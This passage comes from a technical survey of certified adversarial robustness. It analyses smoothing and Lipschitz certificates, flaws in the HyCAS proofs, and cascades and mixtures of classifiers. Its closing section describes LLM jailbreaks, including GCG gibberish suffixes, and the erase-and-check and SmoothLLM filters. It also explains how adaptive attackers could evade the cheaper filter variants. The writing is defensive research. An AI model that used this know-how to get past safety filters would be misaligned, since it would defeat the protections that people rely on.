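On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%.

When converted to per-pixel changes, these results are strong at small ε and weak at large ε. At a radius of 0.435, which covers per-pixel changes of 2/255, Salman and colleagues' best model had 68.2% certified and 86.2% standard accuracy. The best ReLU networks of 2026 have about 65% certified accuracy at 2/255 and around 80% standard accuracy. But the ReLU networks have deterministic proofs and use no extra data, and Salman and colleagues picked their model from all those they had trained. At 8/255, SmoothAdv certifies about 24% and ReLU networks about 36%.

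In 2020, Jeong and Shin added a training penalty for inconsistent predictions on noisy copies of an input. In 2023, Carlini and co-workers removed the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues extended the proof to models that adapt to the input over several noisy steps, and certified these models against per-pixel changes.

### A certificate from one evaluation

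Smoothing can be described equivalently in terms of a Lipschitz constant, and Salman and colleagues used this to give a shorter proof of the certified radius. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean change in the image. It is zero when the vote is tied, so the winner of the vote cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same division works for an ordinary network whose margin has a known Lipschitz constant K:

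R = margin / K

A designer can obtain K by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiplying the limits. Once K is fixed by training, a deterministic certificate requires only one evaluation of the network, one subtraction and one division.

On the toy network, the two weight layers both have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of √2, so K is at most 2. At the input (1, 0), where the margin is 1.5, the certified radius is 0.75, which is exactly the distance to the nearest misclassified point. For per-pixel changes, both layer constants are 2, so their product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.375, although the true value is again 0.75. Like IBP, the product of per-pixel constants does not account for the cancellation of x₂. Designers therefore build these networks for one norm.

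SortNet is designed for robustness to per-pixel changes. Each neuron sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so its output can't change by more than the largest change in any input. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy, more than 4 points above the best ReLU networks from hybrid training, with about the same standard accuracy of 54 to 55%.

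Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, raised this to 41.78% by adding training images generated by a diffusion model, which was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Generated images made up 70% of each epoch. Removing SortNet's dropout, which switches off random neurons to prevent overfitting, cut certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% without the generated images but helped slightly with them.

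The gains were larger for Euclidean certificates. LOT, a network with nearly length-preserving layers, improved from 64.39% to 69.05% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and from 76.62% to 81.42% standard accuracy. That radius is only 0.14, which covers changes of up to 0.65/255 in every pixel at once.

Going beyond a million generated images gave little further benefit at any model size. Networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy tended to gain most, which suggests that the images mainly prevent overfitting. Longer training also helped, and nearly all the best results came from the longest schedules. When Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to De Palma and colleagues' hybrid training, it performed much worse, so the approach doesn't carry over to interval bounds.

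In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues continue this line of work with a new length-preserving layer and a loss that widens the margin on most images.

### HyCAS: random streams inside a limited network

HyCAS, short for Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity, is an attempt to get Euclidean certificates and resistance to per-pixel attacks from one architecture. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, replace each convolution in a residual network with a block of three parallel streams:

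- SNCAN applies a convolution, rescaled so that it should not lengthen any vector.
- RPFAN mixes the channels without changing lengths, then applies a rescaled convolution with randomly drawn weights.
- FDPAN removes high spatial frequencies, mixes the channels and applies another rescaled convolution.

Each stream multiplies its output by 1 + M, where M is a random mask with entries between 0 and 1. A learned weighted average, with separate weights for each channel, then merges the streams.

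Dhar and colleagues argue that each stream has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and that this bound still holds after merging the streams, averaging over the randomness and building a whole network from such blocks. If every class score changes by at most 2 per unit of Euclidean distance in the input, the top class's lead over the runner-up changes by at most 4, so the certified Euclidean radius is the lead divided by 4. They have no useful guarantee for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and test robustness to those only with attacks.

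The table compares HyCAS with the strongest rival in the HyCAS paper's tables. For certified accuracy, that rival is Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, which ties with a Lipschitz network on ImageNet. For accuracy under attack, it is CTRW, which draws random convolution weights. The certified figures use the best noise level for each method.

| Dataset | Certified, ℓ2 radius 1.0: HyCAS (%) | Rival (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255: HyCAS (%) | Rival (%) |
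|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8 | 31.8 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 41.1 | 39.1 | – | – |
| CelebA (faces) | 36.9 | 31.6 | – | – |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 38.5 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| NIH-CXR (chest X-rays) | 41.4 | 34.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| EyePACS (retinas) | 41.5 | 37.5 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K (tissue slides) | 36.9 | 34.2 | 88.2 | 86.7 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reported lead in accuracy under gradient attacks is 7 to 12 points at the strongest settings. On the medical datasets, the leads under AutoAttack are 1.5 to 2.5 points, while the standard deviations over five runs are 2.4 to 3.5 points.

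Dhar and colleagues cite SmoothAdv but leave it out of their certified comparison. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS's best certified accuracy is 70.1% at radius 0.25, 56.7% at 0.5, 36.8% at 1.0 and 12.5% at 2.0. SmoothAdv had already done better at all four radii in 2019, with 73%, 58%, 38% and 18%. Salman and colleagues searched over more noise levels, which favours SmoothAdv, but HyCAS clearly does not improve on the best earlier smoothing results.

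The ℓ2 radii also shrink when converted to per-pixel limits. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per pixel, and covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. HyCAS's certified accuracy is 23.4% at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at radius 2.0, so at 1.74 it lies between those figures. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%.

### Gaps in the HyCAS proof

The CIFAR-10 network has 110 layers, and Lipschitz constants multiply when layers follow one another. A stack of ten blocks, each with constant 2, can reach a constant of 1,024, and a stack of a hundred can reach about 10³⁰.

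Dhar and colleagues' training algorithm handles this by estimating the product and shrinking the last layer's weights until the estimated constant is 2. The limit then holds if the estimate is right, but the lead between classes shrinks by the same factor, so the radius doesn't improve. With ten blocks, a radius of 0.75 needs a lead of 1,536 before the weights shrink.

The estimate itself looks too low, for three reasons:

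- The block's formula applies another random mask after merging the streams. This can double the constant again, and the proof leaves it out.
- Merging with separate weights per channel can increase the constant. Suppose a change of size 1 in the input moves only channel A of one stream and only channel B of another. If the merge takes each channel from the stream that moved it, the output changes by √2.
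- Some of the rescaling relies on power iteration, which approaches a layer's true constant from below. If the true constant is 2 and the estimate is 1.6, the rescaled layer has a constant of 1.25, not 1.

The certification algorithm also wrongly combines certificates for two different classifiers. It computes one radius for the smoothed vote and another for the network with its randomness frozen, then returns the label with the larger radius. At some image, the vote might give "cat" with radius 0.6 and the frozen network "dog" with radius 0.5, so the algorithm returns "cat" and certifies 0.6. At another image 0.1 away, the radii could be 0.5 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", so the algorithm returns "dog" well inside the certified region. Each certificate may be valid for its own classifier, but neither applies to the combined classifier.

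Some reported radii are hard to explain by either smoothing or the Lipschitz certificate. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing can't certify beyond 0.95, yet Dhar and colleagues report 8.52% certified accuracy for HyCAS at radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10 at that noise level. The Lipschitz certificate would need a lead of 8 after the shrinking to reach that radius, which is implausible for a stack this deep. They also describe an optional variant that smooths two parts of the image separately, but they don't attribute these figures to it.

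### Attacks on a single random draw

An attack on a randomised network has to average over the randomness, because an image that fools one draw of the masks and weights may not fool the next. When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers using one noise sample per gradient, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger as they used more samples, up to about 128.

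Dhar and colleagues hold the internal noise fixed while they generate each adversarial image, so each attack uses a single draw. They correctly argue that this keeps the gradients well defined, but the gradients then describe only that draw. They note that attacks that average over internal noise have often broken earlier randomised defences. Their certificate concerns scores averaged over the randomness, so the proofs and the attack tests cover different predictors.

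On chest X-rays at ε = 8/255, HyCAS's accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 88.6% under a 20-step version of AutoAttack's adaptive PGD, while ordinary adversarial training falls from 89.1% to 74.7%. Such a small loss could mean that HyCAS is exceptionally robust or that the attack isn't working. HyCAS also has exactly the same accuracy and standard deviation under that attack as under plain 20-step PGD in all eight combinations of medical dataset and ε. Most other methods' figures differ between the two attacks. Independent runs would be very unlikely to match like this, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

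Peer review doesn't rule out such errors. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, whose accuracy fell to 0% after a change to one line of buggy evaluation code. The decisive test for HyCAS would be to attack it with gradients averaged over about a hundred draws, then measure its accuracy on new draws.

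Dhar and colleagues also certify and attack different networks. They train with Gaussian noise for the certificates and with adversarial images for the attack tests. On HAM10000, standard accuracy is 97.2% in the certified table and 74.6% in the attack table. No single network has been shown to achieve both the certified and the empirical results.

HyCAS is also slow, taking about 15 times as long per evaluation as the ordinary network (5.14 milliseconds against 0.33 on CIFAR-10, and 68.3 against 4.62 on ImageNet). At those speeds, the 100,000 evaluations for one certificate would take 8.6 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 hours on ImageNet, unless batching speeds them up.

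### HySCAN: random weights and random features

HySCAN (Hybrid Space-aware Stochastic Convolution Attention Noise) comes from a larger group that includes several of the same researchers. *Does a Hybrid Space-Aware Randomized Defense Improve Empirical and Certified Adversarial Robustness?* (2026) combines random weights with random attention noise on the network's internal features, during training and use. The reported gains over earlier defences are up to 9.6% in certified robustness and up to 5% in empirical robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy, in tests including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, CelebA, HAM10000 and chest X-rays.

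Both figures are the largest gains over many settings, so typical gains are smaller. The certificates are again Euclidean and the attacks per-pixel, so a CIFAR-10 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every attack at 8/255. The weights are random too, so the 5% counts as robustness only if the attack averages over draws of both the weights and the noise.

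## Combining an accurate model with a certified one at run time

HyCAS's certificates failed partly because its algorithm switches between two classifiers and certifies each one separately. The same problem can affect any system that chooses, for each input, whether an accurate model or a certified one answers. People build such systems because the accuracy gap is large. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with extra pre-training data reaches 98.5% standard accuracy, while the best provable networks at ε = 2/255 reach about 82%. A cascade tries the models in order, a selector chooses one, and a mixture averages their outputs.

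### Cascades

A cascade holds several models in a fixed order, each with its own verifier. For one input it works as follows:

1. Run the first model and look for a proof that its answer is constant within ε of the input.
2. If the proof succeeds, return that answer and report it as certified.
3. If it fails, repeat with the next model.
4. If every proof fails, return the last model's answer without a certificate.

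*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every model's verifier is sound. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and ε = 1. Model 1 answers B below 2 and A above it, while model 2 switches from B to A at 0. The verifier can certify either model at any input more than 1 away from that model's switching point.

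| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | B, no proof | A, proof | A, "certified" |
| x′ = 0.8 | B, proof | A, no proof | B, "certified" |

The two inputs are 0.7 apart, so each lies in the other's perturbation set, yet the cascade certifies a different answer for each. Both proofs are correct, since model 1 answers B at both inputs and model 2 answers A at both. But the cascade uses a different model at x′ than at x, and no verifier checked for that switch.

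Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack called CasA. The cascade's answer can be flipped by any model that disagrees with it at x, or by the last model, which may answer without a proof. CasA targets each of these models in turn, using PGD to look for a nearby input where the earlier models no longer have proofs and the target takes over with a different answer. Mangal and colleagues ran it on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and co-workers had published in 2018. The table shows four of the 15 settings.

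| Setting | Best single model, certified (%) | Cascade, claimed certified (%) | Cascade, accuracy under CasA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 7.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |

In the first row, CasA broke 88.71% of the images that the cascade had certified and classified correctly, compared with 2.7% to 17.7% on CIFAR-10. The cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model in only seven of the 15 settings, all on MNIST, although Mangal and colleagues write that this is almost always the case. On CIFAR-10 the cascade's accuracy was higher in all seven settings, but a stronger attack might reverse that.

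Cascading also lowered standard accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the cascade classified 65.80% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.23% for the best single model.

One way to repair the certificate is to require that some model is provably constant within 2ε of x and that every earlier model gives the same answer at x. At any x′ in the perturbation set, that model is still provably constant within ε, so the cascade stops there or at an earlier model. If it stops at an earlier model, that model's proof at x′ also covers x, so it gives the same answer at both points. The cascade's answer therefore can't change. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a doubled region of this kind to analyse cascades of models that may abstain. It bounds the chance that an attacker can make the cascade err on a random input, which is weaker than a certificate for each image.

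Mangal and colleagues instead propose weighted voting. Each model votes for a class, and the ensemble certifies the winner only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any single rival. This is sound because a certified vote can't change within the perturbation set, and the rule counts every uncertified vote as if it went to the strongest rival. If three models each certify 50 of 100 images, and each of 75 images is certified by two of the models, the vote certifies those 75. On real datasets, they found such gains hard to achieve.

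Voting doesn't help when there is just one accurate model and one certified one. The accurate model's vote is uncertified, so a certificate requires the certified model to hold more than half the weight, and then the accurate model never affects the answer.

### Selectors

*Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) proposes ACE, an architecture with a selector that sends each input either to a small certified network or to a large accurate one. The selector has two versions. In one, a separate network predicts whether the input will be easy to certify. The other uses the entropy of the certified network's class probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is low when the network is confident. If the entropy is at or below a threshold θ, the selector sends the input to the certified network.

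A certificate for the whole system has to cover the choice as well as the answer:

- If the selector provably picks the certified network throughout the perturbation set, the verifier must also prove that this network's answer is constant there.
- If it provably picks the accurate network throughout, the proof has to cover that network instead.
- If the choice could change within the set, the verifier must prove that both networks give the same class throughout.

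Only the first case is useful in practice. The documentation for *ACE*, eth-sri's code for the method, recommends against certifying the accurate network because it is usually much larger and was not trained to be provable.

Even where the certified network is robust, the combined system may not be, because an attacker can change which network the selector picks. Suppose the toy network is the certified one, with input (1, 0), ε = 0.5 and an entropy threshold of θ = 0.5. On the clean input, the margin of 1.5 gives the correct class a probability of 82% and an entropy of 0.48, so the selector picks the certified network. An attacker can move the input to (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.5 and the entropy rises to 0.66. The certified network would still classify this input correctly, but the selector sends it to the accurate network, which the attacker may be able to fool. With θ = 0.67, the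 selector would pick the certified network everywhere in the perturbation set, and the system's certificate would hold.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, ACE reached 90.1% standard and 27.5% certified accuracy. No earlier method had combined such high standard accuracy with meaningful certified accuracy. De Palma's distilled students, which are single networks, average 81.59% standard and 64.43% certified accuracy, so ACE is 8.5 points higher on the first measure and 37 points lower on the second. ACE is better on both measures than De Palma's adversarially trained network, which reached 88.23% and 1.2%. Nobody seems to have published an ACE system built around one of the 2026 students. Such a system should certify more images than the existing one at the same standard accuracy.

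Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the idea to randomised smoothing. Their system, ACES, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input for the selector and another for the certified network, then handles the input in one of three ways:

1. If the selector's vote clearly favours the certified network, return that network's class. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the selector and the network.
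2. If the vote clearly favours the accurate network, return its class with a radius of zero.
3. If the vote is too close to call, return the class that both networks agree on, or abstain if they disagree.

Each of the two statistical tests gets half of the permitted error, so the chance of a false certificate stays within the overall limit.

The table gives results on ImageNet with noise σ = 0.5 and an accurate network that reaches 83.4% by itself. Raising θ sends more images to the smoothed network. The last column gives the share of images for which the selector provably picks the smoothed network under every perturbation within a Euclidean radius of 1.0.

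| θ | Standard (%) | Certified, radius 0.5 (%) | Certified, radius 1.0 (%) | Provably selected, radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 100.0 |

With θ = 0.1, the system keeps two-thirds of the smoothed network's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and gains 22.8 points of standard accuracy. The selector is good at finding images the smoothed network can handle, since 28.2 of the 31.8 points it provably selects are also certified and correct. Changing θ requires no retraining. The accurate network adds almost no running time, because the smoothed models already need thousands of evaluations.

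The remaining images are protected only by the accurate network's own robustness. If that network was trained normally, attacks will succeed on nearly all of these images. The ACE documentation suggests training it adversarially, which would make the system empirically robust on some of the images it can't certify.

### Mixtures and the margin they need

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run both models on every input and average their class probabilities:

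mixture = (1 − α) · accurate + α · robust

Here α is the weight on the robust model at run time and is unrelated to the training coefficient of the same name. The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that throughout the perturbation set, the robust model gives class A a probability at least m higher than any rival's. In the mixture, A's lead over a rival j is

(1 − α) · (accurate_A − accurate_j) + α · (robust_A − robust_j)

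Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the first bracket is never below −1, however badly the accurate model behaves. The second is at least m. The mixture's lead is therefore at least αm − (1 − α), which is nonnegative when

m ≥ (1 − α) / α

At α = 0.8 the threshold is 0.25. If the robust model gives A 65% and j 30%, and the attacker makes the accurate model fully confident in j, A still wins by 0.52 to 0.44. If the robust model gives A 60% and j 35%, the two tie at 0.48. No smaller threshold would work for every accurate model. At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which no model with ordinary probabilities reaches, so the robust model must have more than half the weight.

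A certificate for the robust model alone doesn't guarantee this condition, since it proves only that the margin is positive. On the toy network, the smallest margin of 0.5 corresponds to probabilities of 62.2% and 37.8%, a gap of 0.245. At α = 0.8 the threshold is 0.25, so the worst-case output from the accurate model would flip the answer. At α = 0.81 the threshold falls to 0.235 and the guarantee holds.

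A verifier that bounds the correct class's score lead over each rival can supply the larger margin with no extra work. If Lⱼ is the lower bound on the lead over rival j and is positive, the probability gap is at least

(1 − exp(−Lⱼ)) / (1 + Σ exp(−Lₖ)), summing over all rivals k.

With ten classes and every lead at least 3, the gap is at least 0.66, well above 0.25. With every lead at least 1, the gap is only guaranteed to be at least 0.15, which is below 0.25, so the robust model has a certificate but the mixture does not.

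The mixture returns the robust model's answer wherever the guarantee holds. The accurate model can therefore improve accuracy only on images without a certificate, and this method never certifies more images for the mixture than for the robust model alone.

Mixing also shrinks certified radii. Bai and colleagues derived versions of the guarantee for Lipschitz and smoothed models. A model smoothed with σ = 0.5 that gives the top class a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01 has a certified radius of 1.16, which falls to 0.41 in a mixture with α = 0.8. On CIFAR-10, they compared mixtures with a plain smoothed model that used less noise and had the same standard accuracy. Under the Lipschitz bound, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the tighter bound for smoothing, the plain model could certify more images. Mixing therefore has no clear certified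 advantage over choosing a smaller σ.

### Empirical gains from mixing

The case for mixtures is stronger when the robust model is adversarially trained, because such models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. For an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, Bai and colleagues measured an average probability gap of 0.77 on images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. The accurate model can therefore override many of the robust model's mistakes on clean images without overriding its correct answers under attack. In their tests, accuracy under PGD rose from near zero to more than 30% as α passed 0.5, as the derivation predicts.

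They then let α vary by input, using a small network that takes features from both models and estimates whether the image has been attacked. An attacker can target this network, because lowering α gives the fragile model more weight. A mixing network trained only against PGD attacks that had no access to its gradients kept 57.2% accuracy under those attacks but 40.0% under AutoAttack. Training it on AutoAttack's gradient attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 42.8%, still about 10 points below the robust model alone. Adding an attack designed to lower α made almost no further difference. To keep a guarantee, a designer must enforce a minimum α for all inputs and use that minimum in the threshold.

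Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, return to a fixed α and instead reshape the robust model's scores, so that near-ties become even closer and clear wins stay clear. The transformation has three parameters, and choosing them requires no training:

1. Attack the robust model on 1,000 images and save its scores at the smallest probability margin the attack finds.
2. Try 512 settings of the three parameters. For each, set the threshold so that a chosen share of the correctly classified attacked images, such as 98.5%, stays above it. This fixes α.
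3. Keep the setting that leaves the fewest misclassified clean images above the threshold.

The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop, and the attack takes one to three hours on one GPU. The accurate model's prediction enters the mixture as a probability of 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the others. That class therefore wins only if the robust model's highest class probability exceeds its probability for that class by less than (1 − α)/α, so the robust model's confidence determines which model's class the mixture outputs. On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986 and the threshold is about 0.014.

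The table compares these systems with the robust model inside MixedNUTS. GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations per image. The accurate models score 0% under AutoAttack on all three datasets.

| Dataset | System | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model alone | 93.27 | 71.07 | 121.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 151.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model alone | 75.22 | 42.67 | 77.6 |
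| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 | 107.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 | 117.3 |
| ImageNet | Robust model alone | 78.92 | 59.56 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 | 136.9 |

The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.87 points of accuracy under attack. A mixture has to run both models, which takes 25% to 101% more compute than running the robust model alone.

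None of these figures is certified, because the guarantee requires a proven lower bound on the robust model's margin, and MixedNUTS only estimates the margin by attack. The robust models are also far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle at these radii. The reshaped scores make attacks harder to run. When Bai and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 system through its transformed scores alone, accuracy was 42.97%. Giving the attack a gradient path around most of the transformation lowered accuracy to 41.80%, the figure they report.

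### Abstaining, and its price

A system can also reject any input for which it has no proof. With a single certified model, a proof at the attacked image also shows that the original image gets the same label. If the model classifies the original correctly, an attacker can force a rejection but never an accepted wrong answer, even if the verifier can't certify the original.

For De Palma's distilled students on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that protection would cover the 81.59% of images they classify correctly. But only 64.43% of all images are both classified correctly and certified, so the system would reject 17% of all clean images despite classifying them correctly.

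Letting a cascade reject uncertified inputs doesn't fix the problem, because both conflicting answers in the one-number example came with proofs and would still be returned. However, every answer such a cascade accepts is one that some model gives to the clean input, so an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only if at least one of the models is wrong on that input.

Rejection rules without proofs face a similar trade-off. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that in a two-class problem a classifier that can abstain can become more robust only by doing worse on unperturbed data, whichever region it rejects. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example and answers "don't know" if none is close enough. A strict distance limit stops most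 attacks but also rejects natural inputs, and an extremely strict limit makes the classifier useless.

Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained a classifier and its rejection region together. This classifier was more accurate and more robust than an adversarially trained network that rejects everything near its decision boundary. Laidlaw tested both with versions of the gradient-based attacks PGD and DeepFool before AutoAttack existed, so the robustness figures may be too high.

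How researchers count abstentions can change a result considerably. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothed classifiers to limit what an attacker can infer about private inputs, counts every failed certification as an abstention, because leaving these out would overstate the guarantee. In its attack experiments, the classifier must always return a label, since an attack could otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained, which would make the defence look better than it is.

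## Filters and smoothing for language models

An image classifier that rejects inputs loses accuracy, but refusing is normal behaviour for a language model. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer anyway. Some attackers rewrite the request as a story or role-play, while others keep the request and add text to it. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to search for such text, which usually looks like gibberish.

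### Why pixel bounds do not carry over

A pixel's value can change by any amount up to ε, so one narrow box contains every allowed perturbation of an image. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no small step from one to the next. Replacing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can also choose among about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token additions.

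Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that verifiers that work from a network's weights do not scale to modern language models and lose too much precision on them. Outsiders also cannot run these verifiers on commercial models whose weights are private.

Finally, a prompt has many acceptable answers, and the model often samples its words at random, so there is no single right class for a margin to compare with its rivals. Researchers therefore certify a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a filter flags a prompt or whether a judge (usually another model) labels a response harmful. This guarantee is useful only if the filter or judge is accurate.

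### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, place a safety filter in front of the language model. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows when the attacker adds text at the end of a prompt:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
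3. If the filter flags any version, reject the prompt. Otherwise, pass the original prompt to the language model.

To prove this, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags on its own. An attacker submits P followed by at most d extra tokens. One of the versions in step 2 removes exactly those extra tokens, leaving P, which the filter flags. If the filter is randomised and flags P with probability p, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt with probability at least p, since checking the other versions can only raise the chance of rejection. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts, the detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's rate on the same prompts without an attack.

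The argument holds for any addition of up to d tokens, even by an attacker who knows the defence, and computing the certified rate doesn't require running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. Llama 2, a general language model prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 requests that it had not trained on, although a true rate of about 97% could also produce that result.

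Those figures apply to requests like the ones in AdvBench, which are bluntly worded and average about 16 tokens. The certificate does not apply if the attacker rewords the request itself, because deleting tokens cannot then restore the original. It also does not apply if the attacker adds more than d tokens.

Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if the filter flags even one version. A single flag is enough because attackers have little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, so the certificate only needs to cover harmful prompts altered to look safe. Ordinary smoothing would instead take a majority vote over the versions, which Kumar and colleagues show could never certify more than d/2 added tokens.

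Checking more versions of a prompt causes more false alarms, because the filter can wrongly flag any of them. "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful without its last two words. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions, independently of one another, checking 21 versions would reject about 2% of safe prompts. With d = 20, Kumar and colleagues found that 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. However, those prompts average only about 14 tokens, fewer than the procedure removes, so the test gives little idea of the false-alarm rate on long messages. They also instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request is short and incomplete.

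Checking for up to d added tokens at the end of a prompt takes d + 1 filter calls. If the added tokens could be a single block anywhere in the prompt, the filter must run on every version with a block of up to d tokens removed. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, that is 1,811 calls. If the added tokens can be scattered, covering up to three of them takes 166,751 calls for the same prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' test of scattered additions, covering six tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt, even with short prompts.

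### Cheaper variants and the guarantee they lose

Kumar and colleagues offer three faster variants. RandEC checks a random sample of the versions. GreedyEC repeatedly removes the token whose removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to remove. The table shows how often each detected harmful prompts with 20-token GCG additions, which DistilBERT alone missed every time.

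| Variant | Setting | Detected (%) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of versions | over 90 | under 0.03 |
| GreedyEC | 9 rounds | over 94 | under 0.06 |
| GradEC | 100 rounds | 76 | under 0.4 |

The proof requires the filter to check the version that equals P, but at this setting RandEC includes that version only 30% of the time. If the filter flags no other version, an attack succeeds 70% of the time, and the attacker can resubmit the same prompt until it does. GreedyEC and GradEC may never reach P.

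The measured rates are much higher than 30% because the filter often flags versions close to P as well. But Kumar and colleagues optimised the attacks against the filter's output on the full prompt, ignoring the deletions. An attacker who targeted RandEC itself could search for text that makes the filter classify the versions close to P as safe too, so these detection rates may not hold under an adaptive attack.

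### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts, using random character changes in place of Gaussian noise. They had noticed that GCG's additions stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter a share q of the characters in each, for example by swapping them for random ones.
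2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the safe responses.

Suppose each copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others. (This α is unrelated to the training coefficient.) The defence succeeds if at least half the copies do, so its success probability is

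Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summing over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies at α = 0.8, this gives 99.4%. It would be 96.7% if a five-five tie counted as a failure, but the rule in step 4 resolves ties safely. Voting helps only when α is high enough. At α = 0.6 the result is 83%, and at α = 0.4 it is 37%, worse than using a single copy.

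To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the added text change and succeeds if fewer do. α is then the chance that a random alteration changes at least k of those characters. Their average attacked prompt for Llama 2 has 168 characters, of which 95 are added text. At q = 10%, the defence swaps 16 characters, about nine of them in the added text. The table shows the formula's results for three values of k, with ten copies and an alphabet of 100 characters.

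| k | One copy defeats the attack | Ten copies defeat the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |

Increasing k from 8 to 10 makes a strong guarantee useless, and the defender does not know k for an unseen attack. Taken literally, the assumption also fails whenever two very different additions of the same length both jailbreak the model, because each is a heavily altered version of the other that still works.

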